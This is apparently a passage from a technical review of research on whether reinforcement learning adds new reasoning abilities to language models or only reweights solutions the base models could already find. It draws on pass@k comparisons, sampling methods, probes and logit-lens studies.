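A problem that a model solves 1 percent of the time looks almost impossible judged by one attempt, but the model has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

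Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several model families on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

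Yue and colleagues also found that the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. The base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as its own more typical ones, although this check used only two problems. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every number of attempts tested, so post-training can add solutions when the data supply them.

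If the solutions are already there, better sampling might find them without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* does this by favouring whole responses that the base model considers probable. The method starts with one response, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. If the base model also proposes the new text, with no change in temperature, the method accepts the rewrite with probability

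$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\},$$

where $y$ is the old response, $y'$ the new one and $\alpha$ the power. At $\alpha = 4$, it always accepts a more probable response but accepts one that is half as probable only an eighth of the time.

In the original experiments, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and did better on some programming problems. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the method differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few uncertain positions, much as reinforcement learning does.

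Zhang and colleagues got weaker results with the original method. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of three base models by 2 to 4 points, leaving them 9 to 11 points behind their trained versions. On AIME problems, it was no better overall than taking the most probable token at each step. More responses also ended without an answer, so part of the failure may come from using the sampler on long texts. Favouring probable responses does not seem to account for the full gain on hard problems.

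According to Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Venhoff and colleagues showed in 2025 that base models already contain directions associated with reasoning. On this account, post-training teaches a model when to use those directions. This would fit the failure of Zhang's fixed rules, because the ability to check a step is of little use if the model doesn't apply it at the right time.

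Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained probes to detect them from its internal states. These probes worked about equally well at every stage. Another probe, trained to distinguish early from late stages, scored 0.93 at the final answer token but near chance (0.5) at the reasoning tokens.

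This suggests that training changed the model most where it gives its answer. "Final" refers to the position in the text, not to the last layers. The evidence is also limited because accuracy rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and the first stage examined already had 200 steps of training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, or three more problems out of 128.

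### Evidence for new abilities

Pass@k can overstate what a base model can do, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning improved performance at every number of attempts.

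But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of Yue's results. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one correct argument for 24 of them. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

The total number of problems solved can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

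This is the strongest evidence here against the view that reinforcement learning only changes how often a model produces solutions it could already find. Still, a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is capable of solving. If its success rate were 0.2 percent, it would fail all 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time, so some such problems would become "solvable" if the same model were tested again. Running a second set of attempts on the base model would show how many.

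Some internal evidence also points to new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but had one by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviours built from scratch. But, as with the crosscoder features, training may only have put existing features to new use.

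*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides, which is that errors compound over many steps. If training raises the success rate on each of ten steps from 50 to 90 percent, the success rate on the whole solution rises from about 0.1 to 35 percent. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

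The new ability might instead lie in combining steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but notes that it is unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones. None of this settles what the late layers do, because a model could solve new problems by making better choices over many tokens without doing more computation for each one.

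### Answers that appear in later layers

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from a model's layers at each step of its written reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5 chat models with models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Across five models and seven tests, written reasoning raised average accuracy from 27.0 to 68.6 percent. But some of the text came after the model had apparently settled on its answer. Replacing these steps with unrelated text barely changed accuracy, so a long response is not necessarily evidence of long deliberation. The lens can also miss progress. In one example, the model had already derived that a sum was at least 16, but the probability of "16" as the answer rose only at the next step.

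The probability of the correct answer often rose sharply near the end of the network. At 32 billion parameters, this late rise was stronger in the reasoning-trained model than in the chat model. The difference was much smaller at 7 billion parameters.

We would expect the late rise at 32 billion parameters under the deliberation reading, but it is weak support. The comparison is with chat models, so it does not show how reasoning training changes a base model. The 7-billion-parameter models may also differ in pretraining, since Yue and colleagues describe the reasoning model of that size as built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A fixed bonus near the output could also make an answer appear late.

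To test whether the late signal mattered, Li and colleagues removed the answer token's direction at four depths and checked whether the model's answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, planning puzzles were most affected 86 percent of the way through the network, where 55 percent of answers switched. Mathematics problems were most affected halfway through, where 40 percent switched, compared with 10 percent in the late layers. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, at the intervention strength that most changed the answer's probability.

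The mathematics result is closer to the earlier finding that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning use about the same effective depth as their base models. That study measured how much the layers contribute, while Li and colleagues measured when a particular answer becomes readable. Reasoning training could make the answer readable later without changing how much the layers contribute, for example by teaching the model to finish writing its working before it answers.
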